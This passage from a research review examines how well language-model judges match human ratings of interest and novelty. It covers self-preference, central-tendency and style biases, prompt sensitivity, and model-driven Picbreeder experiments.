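### Reasons, and the pull of difficulty

A model could give the same ratings as people but for different reasons. To look into this, Mishra and colleagues surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for some of the world's strongest school students. The competitors rated how much each of eleven criteria, such as an elegant statement or a surprising result, matters in making a problem interesting. Their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important" for every criterion. Each model answered 50 times,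 and most models used only one or two of the options for each criterion. Only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B reflected the competitors' spread of answers well.

These questions were about problems in general. The competitors also rated four Olympiad-level problems each, but most problems got only one or two responses, too few to compare with a model's ratings. A model's stated preference for elegance also may not affect its ratings.

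The ratings themselves give a better clue to what the models respond to. Most models' interest ratings were more closely related to difficulty ratings than the average person's were. R² between the two ratings, computed separately for each Prolific participant, averaged 0.47, with large differences between people. It was at least 0.90 for the four models labelled as reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and o3 reached 0.96. GPT-5 was at 0.86, and only Llama 4 Scout and Mistral 7B were below 0.80.

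Noise may explain part of this gap. A person's correlation is based on single ratings of ten problems, while a model can rate each problem 20 times, and averaging those ratings would raise its correlation. But the gap is large, and at a correlation of 0.90, a model's interest ratings add little information to its difficulty ratings. In this set, a judge may have been able to match people fairly well just by noticing which problems were hard. Relying on difficulty in this way would be a serious weakness in a monitor for a system whose tasks keep getting harder.

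### Problems that models wrote

In OMNI-EPIC, models write nearly everything in the archive, so it matters whether the agreement extends to items that models wrote. Mishra and colleagues had Mistral 7B, o3 and a Qwen reasoning model write 30 competition problems each. They discarded 12 invalid ones, all from Mistral 7B, and chose 24 of the rest. A new group of 30 people rated these without knowing that models had written them, and 15 people rated each problem.

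People found many of the model-written problems interesting. Average ratings were 59 for Mistral 7B's problems, 62 for o3's and 63 for Qwen's, and the differences were not significant. The models were much worse at predicting which of these problems people would like than they were with human-written problems. The highest correlation with people's ratings was 0.336, from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and it was not statistically significant. It corresponds to an R² of about 0.11, compared with at least 0.48 for every model on the human-written problems. The models that had matched people best on the human-written problems did no better than the others here. If anything, they did worse, though this could be chance.

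The researchers suggest that the two kinds of problem differ systematically, since their embeddings fall into separate regions. The second test was probably also harder, because all 24 problems were meant to be interesting, so none was an obviously dull sum like 28 + 13, and because averages of 15 ratings are noisy. Even so, this test is closer to the task of a judge in an open-ended system, which must also choose among model-written items that were all meant to be interesting.

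### GPT-4o on photographs

How researchers ask the question can make agreement look much better than it is. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) showed 1,000 Flickr photographs to paid online workers and to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Five workers answered yes or no for each image, and GPT-4o answered five times. The majority answers matched on 92.9% of the images.

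However, almost every answer was yes. At least four of the five workers agreed on 91.9% of the images, and they called 99.9% of those interesting. Always answering yes would therefore have matched people on 99.9% of these images, while GPT-4o matched them on 93.6%. Abdullahu and Grabner call their single-image results meaningless. OMNI-EPIC's judge also approved nearly everything, so its raw agreement with people would be just as hard to interpret.

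The researchers then asked GPT-4o which image was more interesting in each of 2,500 pairs. In 36% of the pairs, it chose whichever image came second, even after they swapped the order. They dropped those pairs, and on the rest GPT-4o agreed with the majority of workers 66.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If its answers to the dropped pairs were no better than guesses, its agreement across all pairs would be about 60%.

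People's judgments were not a very reliable standard either. At least four of five workers agreed on 56.3% of the pairs, compared with the 37.5% expected if they had answered at random. The workers earned one cent per answer, and some may have barely looked at the pairs. In one pair, all five preferred a bird, while GPT-4o chose an insect every time because of its intricate metalwork. The researchers suspect that the workers hadn't noticed the insect was a sculpture.

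### A steady judge is not always a right one

GPT-4o was far more consistent than the workers, giving the same answer at least four times out of five on 95.5% of pairs. But a judge can give repeatable answers that aren't valid, meaning they don't measure what they are supposed to.

Ono Filho (2026), an independent researcher, let language models write continuously with no task in *Interrupting the Loop*. He had Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, score short passages from 0 to 10, separately for surprise, coherence and connection (whether a passage joins distant parts of the text in a way that makes sense). None of these is interest, although surprise is close to it.

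Two versions of the writing system happened to produce identical text, so Opus 5 scored the same 79 passages twice. Ono Filho also compared Opus 5 with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and with three human readers. The correlations below compare rankings, and each Opus 5 score is the median of five attempts.

| Comparison | Measure | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
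| Opus 5 with itself, 79 passages | Identical scores | 91% | 85% | 71% |
| Opus 5 with Kimi K2.6, 140 passages | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Opus 5 with Kimi K2.6, 160 other passages | Correlation | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Opus 5 with the average of three readers, 63 passages | Correlation | 0.58 | not rated | 0.52 |

The first row measures only repeatability. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, varied less than Opus 5 when it scored the same passage several times, but only because it gave nearly everything a zero for connection. Opus 5's agreement with Kimi K2.6 makes it less likely that the scores reflect the taste of one model family. The two families could still share a taste, though, and the two models agree with each other more than Opus 5 agrees with people.

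Only the last row compares the judge with people, and its correlation of 0.58 is respectable. The readers' correlations with one another on surprise ranged from 0.25 to 0.71. But Ono Filho picked the passages to cover the full range of the judge's surprise scores, which can inflate a correlation. Some passages could also include sentences the experimenter inserted, a flaw that later parts of the study corrected.

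These judges are newer than GPT-5, the most recent model in the two studies of interest judgments. Later models may judge interest better, but the mathematics study gives no reason to assume so, since a 2023 model matched the spread of human ratings better than GPT-5 did.

### Where people disagree

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, for quality rather than interest. Most datasets have only a few ratings per item, so this one shows more clearly where people differ. They compared people's average ratings with scores from language models, reward models (which score answers during another model's training) and models prompted to act as judges, including GPT-4o.

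For all three kinds of model, the match was much weaker on answers that divided the raters and on answers that people rated about equally good. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because noise makes up more of the difference between average ratings when they are close together. A second group of 25 people would probably also match the first group less well in those cases. The image study found a similar drop, with GPT-4o agreeing with the majority on 73.8% of pairs when at least four workers agreed and on 56.5% when fewer did.

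In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute Jiang and colleagues' better-known claim, that different models give strikingly similar answers, but don't challenge the results on judges. Schaeffer and colleagues paid for a small set of human answers to use as a baseline and came to suspect that models had written most of them. Anyone who collects human ratings of interest online could have the same problem.

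### Whose interest?

An average rating of 50 could mean that everyone is mildly interested, or that half are fascinated and half are bored. The difference matters for an open-ended system. On Picbreeder, for example, an image needed only one enthusiastic visitor to start a new branch. A judge that predicts the average well may still undervalue items that a few people would love.

It also matters which people the average includes. The participants in the mathematics study already liked maths, and Mishra and colleagues note that their two groups leave out beginners and experts. They suggest that a tutoring system should follow what suits the learner, while a system that picks research problems may have to meet a higher standard. Whoever builds a drift monitor has to make this choice before anyone can interpret its scores.

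A community's interest can differ from both, and it may show more in what people do than in how they answer a survey. In earlier work, Abdullahu and Grabner estimated how widely interesting a photograph was from how many Flickr users had marked similar ones as favourites. Favourites reflect real choices, but they record only approval and may reflect the habits of one website's users.

Abdullahu and Grabner tried to get particular groups' views from GPT-4o by telling it that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and in one of two age ranges. After they removed pairs where the order of the images affected the answer, GPT-4o gave the same answer under all eight descriptions for each of the remaining 116 pairs. These may have been the easiest choices, which would make differences less likely. The description did have an effect with stereotyped pictures, where GPT-4o found cars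 more interesting as a man and pink flowers more interesting as a woman. Neither result suggests that a short description is enough to make a model represent a real group.

### From a fixed set to a changing archive

Most of these comparisons test whether a judge ranks a fixed set of items as people do. A drift monitor has to detect whether the whole output is becoming more or less interesting over time, and a judge that ranks items well can still fail to detect this.

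Suppose people rate three early tasks 50, 60 and 70, and three later ones 20, 30 and 40. A judge that gives 50, 60 and 70 both times has an R² of 1 within each batch but misses the 30-point fall. This could easily happen if the judge compares each item mainly with others from the same period. People's interest also depends on what they have already seen. Participants in the mathematics study rated only ten problems each, so their answers can't show how they would feel about the two-hundredth problem of the same kind.

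Averaging over hundreds of items largely cancels out the monitor's random errors, so even a judge that agrees only moderately with people might detect a small decline. But a consistent bias, such as a preference for harder problems, remains in the average and can grow as the archive changes.

Testing whether a judge can detect drift would require the same people to rate items from early and late in a long run, to see whether the judge's average moved with theirs. None of these studies did this. Ono Filho came closest, comparing average scores for text produced under different conditions. For surprise, the readers' average scores ranked the main conditions in the same order as the judge's. Readers gave 1.5 to text from a model left to itself, 3.6 when a penalty discouraged repetition, and about 6.5 when the system also introduced a new subject at regular intervals. For coherence, readers gave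 7.7 to the text without new subjects and between 5.7 and 6.3 to the text with them, but Opus 5 did not score the text with new subjects lower.

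## Do model judges favour the familiar?

A judge that agrees fairly well with people on average can still misjudge the items that matter most to an open-ended system. Familiarity bias is a tendency to score items higher because they resemble the judge's training data. A judge with this bias would undervalue odd intermediate results and keep giving high scores to an archive that was filling with clichés.

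Three other errors can look like familiarity bias and distort a drift signal. A judge may avoid the ends of its scale, which makes every change look smaller than it is. It may reward text that merely sounds novel, so scores can rise while the ideas get worse. It may also favour text that it wrote itself, so scores can jump when someone replaces the model that writes the items. Most of the evidence concerns the novelty of research ideas, which is narrower than interest, since an idea can be both new and dull.

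### Predictable text and a model's own text

Researchers often measure how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens w₁ … w_N, the perplexity is:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gave every token in the text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A low perplexity means the text is close to what the model would predict.

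In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), models judged which of two responses was better. Most tended to choose the response with the lower perplexity, and perplexity affected their choices more than it affected people's. The models also had lower perplexity on their own responses. A model may therefore favour its own text because the text is predictable to it, which would make self-preference a form of familiarity bias. The experiment left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because the researchers could not obtain their perplexities.

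Later work suggests that perplexity is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges compared answers in different languages, such as a correct one in Chinese and an incorrect one in English. The correlation between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. Judges also favoured some languages over others even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

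*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how judges treat their own and other models' outputs at similar levels of perplexity. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio, which is above 1 when judges favour their own outputs, was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. Self-preference depended more on whether a judge could tell that an output was its own than on perplexity. On the coding benchmark, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges recognised as theirs.

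A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score for its own response with a trusted "gold" judgment of the same response, and counts only the difference as bias. If the judge were scoring interest, the gold judgments would have to come from people.

None of these experiments measured interest, and predictable wording is different from a familiar idea. A strange idea in plain prose can have low perplexity. Self-preference is easier to connect with open-ended systems such as The AI Scientist, whose model scores its own ideas. If the same model writes the whole archive, a constant bonus for its own text would not change the trend. But switching to a generator whose writing the judge favoured could raise the average score even if the items were no better.

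### Experts and judges disagree about research questions

Judges can also misjudge the novelty of text that another model wrote. For *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) collected 1,434 research questions by having Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro infer the question behind each of a set of recent computer-science papers. Other models then read the work that had influenced each paper and proposed five questions of their own.

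For 50 of these cases, two experts judged whether the authors' question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious, without knowing where either came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, made the same comparisons.

| Evaluator | Chose the authors' question | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
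| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, and the two models in 52%. An expert and a model agreed less often, in 22% to 40% of cases.

Neither judge was GPT-5.5, so self-preference doesn't explain the result. If anything, self-preference should have made Gemini favour the authors' questions, because Gemini had worded them. A simple familiarity bias doesn't explain the result either. A judge that rewarded resemblance to the background papers should have preferred the authors' questions, which were closer to those papers than GPT-5.5's were (an average similarity of 0.612 compared with 0.590 when there was one background paper).

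The judges may instead have responded to a familiar form. The experts said many of the generated questions imitated the way papers describe a research gap, but were narrow and too tied to the background papers. The researchers then had Gemini rate how closely each question was tied to its sources, from 0 to 3. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while even the least tied of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.35. Gemini could apparently detect the narrowness but did not count it against a question's novelty.

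The format of the comparison probably exaggerates the judges' preference. GPT-5.5 had five attempts at each question and only the best one counted. The highest of five noisy scores will often beat a single score. Scoring the questions side by side rather than separately also raised the share of cases in which both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors', from 27.2% to 49.1% across the whole benchmark.

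### The pull toward the middle

The best evidence that judges avoid extreme scores comes from *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026), which introduced a benchmark called RINoBench. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers had rated the papers' novelty, and Schopf and Färber converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). A language model condensed each paper into a short description of its idea. Seven models were then given the titles and abstracts of related work and scored the 277 ideas in the test set.

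The models' written reasons were much like the reviewers', but their scores were not. The models gave mostly 3s and 4s, and none correctly identified an idea as not novel. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same pattern in six more models, although Gemini 3 Pro occasionally got an extreme score right.

The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. A high F1 means the judge found most of the ideas at a given level and put few others there. The last column is the average over the five levels. The first row shows the estimated scores of a program that picks levels at random, given how many test ideas were at each level. This estimate does not come from either paper.

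| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 9 | 21 | 24 | 24 | 15 | 19 |
| o3 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 35.6 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 32.2 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 41.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 48.3 | 24.3 | 0.0 | 15.1 |

None of the four does better than chance by this average, because they almost never get the extremes right. A judge that answered 3 every time would miss by 0.86 points on average, less than any of the seven models in Schopf and Färber's study. Those models missed by about one point on average, which Schopf and Färber find somewhat reassuring.

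One weakness of the benchmark is that its ideas date from 2022 and 2023, while the judges' training data includes several years of follow-up work. The judges may therefore rate an idea as ordinary even though it was new to its reviewers. This might lower the scores of the most novel ideas, but it wouldn't explain why the models overrated the least novel ones.

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa propose that a model's "latent belief" about an idea is more accurate than the cautious score it gives. Their method has the model reason about novelty in words, without numbers. A simple classifier, trained on the reviewers' scores, then predicts the idea's novelty level from the model's internal activations at the end of this reasoning. The model reads a description of that level and finishes its answer. Across nine open models, the method improved the average F1 by 22.3% over the best alternative, to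 between 20.0 and 25.2, and most of the models could now identify some ideas at both extremes of novelty.

That is only a little above random guessing, and the reason for the improvement is less certain than the improvement itself. The classifier has learned from the reviewers' scores how common each level is, so it may use the extremes more often without detecting any belief in the model. When the researchers applied the classifier at the start of the reasoning, F1 averaged about 20.0 over the nine models, compared with 22.3 at the end, so most of what the classifier uses is present before the model has compared the idea with anything. But training the models themselves further on the same scores worked less well, which suggests that the activations do contain something useful.

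Whatever its cause, the pull toward the middle lowers the scores of the most novel ideas, as familiarity bias would, but it also raises the scores of the least novel ones. If the true novelty of a system's ideas fell from 4.5 to 1.5 on average, the average score from a judge that gave only 3s and 4s could fall by one point at most.

### Wording that sounds novel

Presentation can also help or hurt an idea. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took ideas from 600 papers and used DeepSeek-V3 to prepare 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by stressing how novel the idea was or making it part of a grand vision. Others changed the substance, by removing the supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information. A few changed both, for example by describing a hollow idea in visionary language.

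Four general-purpose models gave the version with better substance a higher score in only 50.4% of comparisons, with ties counted as failures. When choosing between a sound idea in plain language and a weak one in persuasive language, they chose the sound one 55.4% of the time on average, but individual models differed widely. When given no background literature, Qwen3.5-4B chose the sound idea in 94% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 1%.

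Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style barely helped. Ji and colleagues got better results when a separately trained model described each text's style to the judge before the judge scored it. The sound idea then won 89.9% of the time.

The effect on novelty scores was probably smaller than the paper's title suggests. Ji and colleagues found that changing only the style moved scores by an average of 0.566 points across five criteria, but clarity moved by 1.185 and feasibility by 0.702. If the average weights all five criteria equally, novelty, significance and rigour moved by only about 0.3 points on average. The measure also ignores direction, so it can't show whether stressing novelty raises a novelty score. Small shifts can still change which ideas a filter selects. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, a change of style replaced 15.9% of the top 30.

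In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals for research quality, then looked for words that were more common in articles above the median score. "Novel" appeared in 12.0% of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored above the median and in 6.1% of those below it. The word may have raised the scores, or it may simply be more common in good articles or in certain fields, since it often occurs alongside terms from cell biology and drug research.

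### Favoured topics

Thelwall, who looked mainly at subject matter, found that GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to surveys and to articles about patients or students. He had no expert scores for the same articles, so he couldn't rule out that the differences in score reflect real differences in quality.

Comparing models avoids some of this difficulty. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did. Both scored the same articles, so at least one must be biased about that topic. Each model also gave its higher scores to somewhat different articles when it read the full text instead of the title and abstract.

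A judge's preference for certain topics could easily be mistaken for drift. If a system moved from questions about students to questions about genes, GPT-OSS-120B's average rating might rise, and a move in the other direction might set off an alarm. People would not necessarily have become more or less interested in either case.

### How much depends on the prompt

A judge can have these biases only if its preferences are fairly stable. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) show how easily novelty judgments can change. Their first test used highly rated ICLR 2026 papers whose reviewers had praised their originality, and poorly rated ones whose reviewers had disputed it. For a second test, they replaced the poorly rated papers with ideas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced from a single prompt, which they assumed would be less novel. A computer-science professor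 who checked 30 pairs, mostly ones the strongest judge had got wrong, chose the human idea every time.

Some judges did well when the differences were this large. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average F1 of 80.5 when deciding whether a human-written idea was novel. That is far above the RINoBench results, but the judge only had to separate two extreme groups rather than five levels.

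Small changes to the prompt had large effects. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs with a generated idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the second, shorter prompt, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. When the verdict on a pair changed, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong, whether or not the researchers' assumption about the generated ideas holds.

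More reasoning helped little, and a prompt change that helped one model often hurt another. Sternlicht and colleagues also had judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, and changing only the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. If someone edited a drift monitor's prompt halfway through a run, a jump in the scores might likewise come entirely from the new wording.

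### How an idea can benefit from hiding its prior work

An idea's novelty depends on what already exists, so nobody can determine it from the description alone. A judge that sees only the description has to compare the idea with whatever the text mentions and whatever the model retained from training. Suppose two people propose the same combination of two known methods. One names both methods and cites their source papers, while the other gives the methods new names and cites nothing. If the judge doesn't recognise the renamed methods, the second proposal will seem more novel, although it is the same idea described less honestly.

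Letting the judge search the literature, the obvious remedy, can cause new errors. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which adding related papers turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one case, the judge had agreed with reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel, but after reading papers about each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another, the judge had recognised an idea as a mixture of known components, but judged it novel when the retrieved papers did not contain the same combination. The judge seems to have relied on the retrieved papers and disregarded its prior knowledge.

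Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, describe a related problem with evidence. If a tested idea and an untested one have identical descriptions, a judge that sees only the text can't tell them apart. In ten of 26 blind comparisons, the judge rated an untested rewrite above the version that researchers had carried out. Access to the literature did not prevent this. The judge may have been right in some of these cases, since a rewrite can improve an idea.

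These experiments make it plausible that hiding prior work would raise a score, but none of them removed only the references from a description, so the size of the effect is unknown. OMNI-EPIC partly guards against this by showing its judge similar tasks from the archive, but its embedding search could miss an old task that was worded differently enough.

### People undervalue novelty too

If models learn their taste from people, they may also learn people's mistakes. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, but also to proposals close to their own expertise, so they were not simply rewarding what they knew best.

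Citations can also undervalue new work, at least in its first few years. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, classed papers as novel if they cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but they took longer to attract citations and tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors.

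A language model could learn this caution from reviews and other writing about research. Thelwall's results are consistent with that idea but don't prove it. An earlier study of 122,331 articles in a British research assessment found that experts tended to give lower scores to education and qualitative research, and higher scores to articles written in the first person. GPT-OSS-120B likewise gave lower scores to articles about students and higher scores to articles that used "we". The two studies used different collections of articles, and both patterns may partly reflect differences in quality.

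The benchmarks have a related limitation because their correct answers come from reviewers. A judge that scored perfectly on RINoBench would reproduce any bias those reviewers had against unusual ideas. Schopf and Färber also removed papers whose reviewers disagreed by more than one point, which cut the collection from 6,410 papers to 3,535. Sternlicht and colleagues left out papers with conflicting comments on originality. These decisions make the labels more reliable, but they exclude contested ideas, which are likely to include some stepping stones.

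### From research ideas to tasks and artifacts

There is direct evidence that model judges avoid extreme novelty scores when rating research ideas, and that presentation and prompts affect their verdicts. It is less certain that they prefer familiar ideas, because no experiment has separated this preference from the effects of wording, quality and the judge's other tendencies. For game tasks, pictures and other artifacts, this preference is still an inference.

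The closest evidence on artifacts concerns what models create. In *Cultural Alien Sampler*, Artiles, Yakura and colleagues (2025) built an open-ended art system that keeps adding concepts to a pool and combining them into pictures. When GPT-4o chose the new concepts from a fixed list, on average 59.0% of them also appeared in its other runs. When it could suggest any concept, this rose to 74.3%. In runs of 200 steps, the unrestricted version had almost stopped finding new ideas by step 25 and then kept returning to similar ones.

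People looking at single pictures might not notice this repetition, which was clear only across many pictures. In shorter runs where GPT-4o chose from the list, raters found no significant difference in originality between its pictures and those based on art students' choices. The experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o would judge an unfamiliar picture, because a model can keep suggesting the same things and still recognise a good idea from elsewhere.

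Some of the findings on research ideas may apply to OMNI-EPIC better than others. One generator writes all of its task descriptions, so differences in style may matter less than they do among papers by thousands of authors. Its judge answers yes or no, so it can't give a middle score, but it could still be biased toward calling tasks interesting, which may be one reason it rejected so few.

A direct test of familiarity bias would need tasks or pictures that people find equally interesting but that differ in how common they are. If a judge consistently scored the common ones higher, neither quality nor a general reluctance to give extreme scores could explain the difference. Researchers would also have to describe all the items in the same style, so that the judge could not respond to the wording.

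## What happens when a model chooses in people's place?

Most of the studies above compare a model's verdict with people's verdicts on the same item. In an open-ended system, each choice also changes the next options, so the effects of a slight preference can build up over thousands of choices. In two experiments from 2026, a model made all the choices and the researchers looked at what accumulated. In one, Earle and colleagues replaced the users of the site Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take in images as well as text.

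### A session without people

A session starts with 100 images from the shared archive, 20 from each of five groups: the top-rated, the best-rated recent ones, the most branched, the latest and a random sample. The model, normally Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, either branches from one of these or starts from random networks. It then sees 15 images and picks one or more as parents of the next 15. At the twentieth generation, it must publish one image to the archive and give it a title.

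Earle and colleagues fixed the session length because the models, when free to decide when to stop, published quickly and ended the session, often with one small variation after another on the same image. People's sessions varied far more in length. Half lasted eleven generations or fewer, and the longest lasted 765.

Once the archive holds 100 images, a copy of the model with no memory of earlier sessions rates a sample of the archive from 1 to 5 after every five new publications. The program never deletes an image for a low rating, but the ratings determine two of the five groups of images that each session starts from. This makes the ratings a weak filter, since highly rated images are more likely to be shown when the next session begins.

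Earle and colleagues ran each setting six times, with 2,000 sessions per run. They compared the results with 9,758 images that people had published on the original site, and with the ancestry of those images. They also ran a version in which every choice was random.

### Four measures of an archive

Semantic recall measures how well an archive covers ordinary things. Earle and colleagues used SigLIP 2 to find the image in the archive nearest to each of 1,824 names of kinds of object, then combined the results. SigLIP 2 is a pretrained model that places pictures and words in the same space, so a picture of a fox should lie near the word "fox". They define the measure as a distance, which would make low values better, but they treat high values as better, so the published numbers are probably similarities.

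Visual coverage measures how widely the images spread. A program picks 100 representative images c₁ … c₁₀₀, starting at random and then always taking the image furthest from those it already has. It draws a sphere of the same size around each and finds the smallest radius at which the spheres contain every image x in the archive:

r = maxₓ minᵢ dist(x, cᵢ)

Semantic coverage is the same calculation applied to descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each image, and an embedding model turns the captions into points. If all the images were nearly alike, both radii would be small. But adding a thousand copies of an image already in the archive would leave the radii unchanged, so coverage measures how widely an archive's images vary and can fail to reflect how many are repeats.

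The fourth measure, tree balance, describes the family tree of published images. It is high when the branches have similar numbers of descendants and low when a few branches have most of them. Random branching tends to produce a very balanced tree, so a higher value is not always better.

### Little more variety than chance

The table shows the averages for the main settings, which the next few paragraphs explain.

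| Who or what chooses | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, a quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, all selections random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
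| Model, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, ten steps of memory | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Model, full memory and a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Model, 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

With the default settings, Gemini's coverage differed only slightly from chance, within the margin of error, but its semantic recall was clearly higher. Gemini's choices made the images more recognisable, but the archive as a whole was no more varied than one that nobody had steered.

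The two kinds of archive look different despite their equal coverage. The random archives mostly lack recognisable forms, while the model's archives tend to contain dozens of insignificant variations on the same form. Foxes and fishbones kept appearing in one of the model's archives.

People did better than the default model on all three measures of quality and variety, but the comparison isn't quite even. Earle and colleagues don't state how many of the human images they used to calculate the human scores. If they used all 9,758, people had an advantage over runs of about 2,000 images, since a larger archive has more chances to include something unusual or to match a given noun. They also designed the measures to capture a boldness and refinement they had already seen in the human archive. They suggest a controlled study in which people judge the archives, which would be a more independent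 test.

### Noise, memory and personalities

Earle and colleagues changed three things that might explain the gap. They first replaced some of the model's selections with random ones. When a quarter were random, coverage rose and semantic recall held steady. With more randomness, the images became harder to recognise. In the most extreme version, every selection within a session was random, and the model only chose which images to branch from and rated the results. Recall was 0.082, compared with 0.080 for pure chance. Earle and colleagues take this as a sign that branching and rating alone can steer the archive, though perhaps very slowly. The difference is about twice the standard error of each figure, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

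Noise barely changed the shape of the family tree. Even when the archive held more varied images, the model kept branching from the same few. Earle and colleagues call this "stubborn favoritism" and think it could hinder using such models to drive an open-ended search.

The second change was to the model's memory. By default, the model receives the current images and the previous step of the session. With no memory, it often published duplicates. Visual coverage fell well below chance when the model had ten steps of memory, and several of these runs produced large numbers of almost photographic soda-can lids seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier explanations reinforced whatever aim it had settled on, though they did not test this.

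Coverage recovered when the model could see the whole session, including the 100 images from the archive. But Earle and colleagues also added a prompt there that asked for novelty and told the model not to publish anything "redundant or boring", so either change, or both, could explain the recovery. Many of the images were also noisy and abstract.

Finally, they tried to imitate a crowd by starting each session with one of 1,000 short personality traits written by another model, such as preferring images that evoke campfire smoke. With only ten traits, the agents each kept to their own part of the archive. One, searching for the dry red of terracotta clay, filled its part with nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 traits, semantic coverage reached 0.734, within the margin of error of people's 0.730, and visual coverage came close to people's.

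This is the models' best result, but also the one for which the measures are least reliable. Between 10 and 20% of these archives consisted of fine, mostly grey patterns that people can't interpret. Gemini writes the captions, so if it described one grey texture as feathers and another as television static, the two would count as far apart even though they would look much the same to a person. The researchers' companion page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), compares these patterns to "fooling" images, which a neural network labels with high confidence although people see nothing in them. Visual coverage and semantic recall also rely on pretrained models, so none of the three measures can fully show whether an archive still makes sense to people.

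### Two routes to a car

Earle and colleagues also compared two lineages that end in similar pictures of a car, counting only the published images. In the human lineage, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car. The model's lineage began with an image the model titled "Chrome Bird" and went on to "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View" and "Vintage Chrome". It then moved through an insignia and a hood ornament to "Chrome Roadster", "Chrome Speedster" and "Chrome Streamliner".

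The people who branched from the face and the frog were not trying to make a car, just as nobody picked the Skull's ancestors for looking like a skull. The model's second image was already about cars, and so were the next seven. Later sessions couldn't read the earlier titles, so each new copy of the model must have arrived at the theme again from the picture. Earle and colleagues conclude that people take larger steps in meaning between publications.

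One pair of lineages can't establish this, particularly as the researchers chose the pair because the endings matched. The low tree balance in the default runs is also consistent with it, but tree balance measures how concentrated the branching was, not how far each step went. A stronger test would measure the distance between parent and child across both archives.

### What the prompt asked for

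The system prompt printed in the paper includes the sentence "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects." Picbreeder's users had no such instruction, so the drift toward the familiar in the results so far may reflect the prompt rather than the model's own taste.

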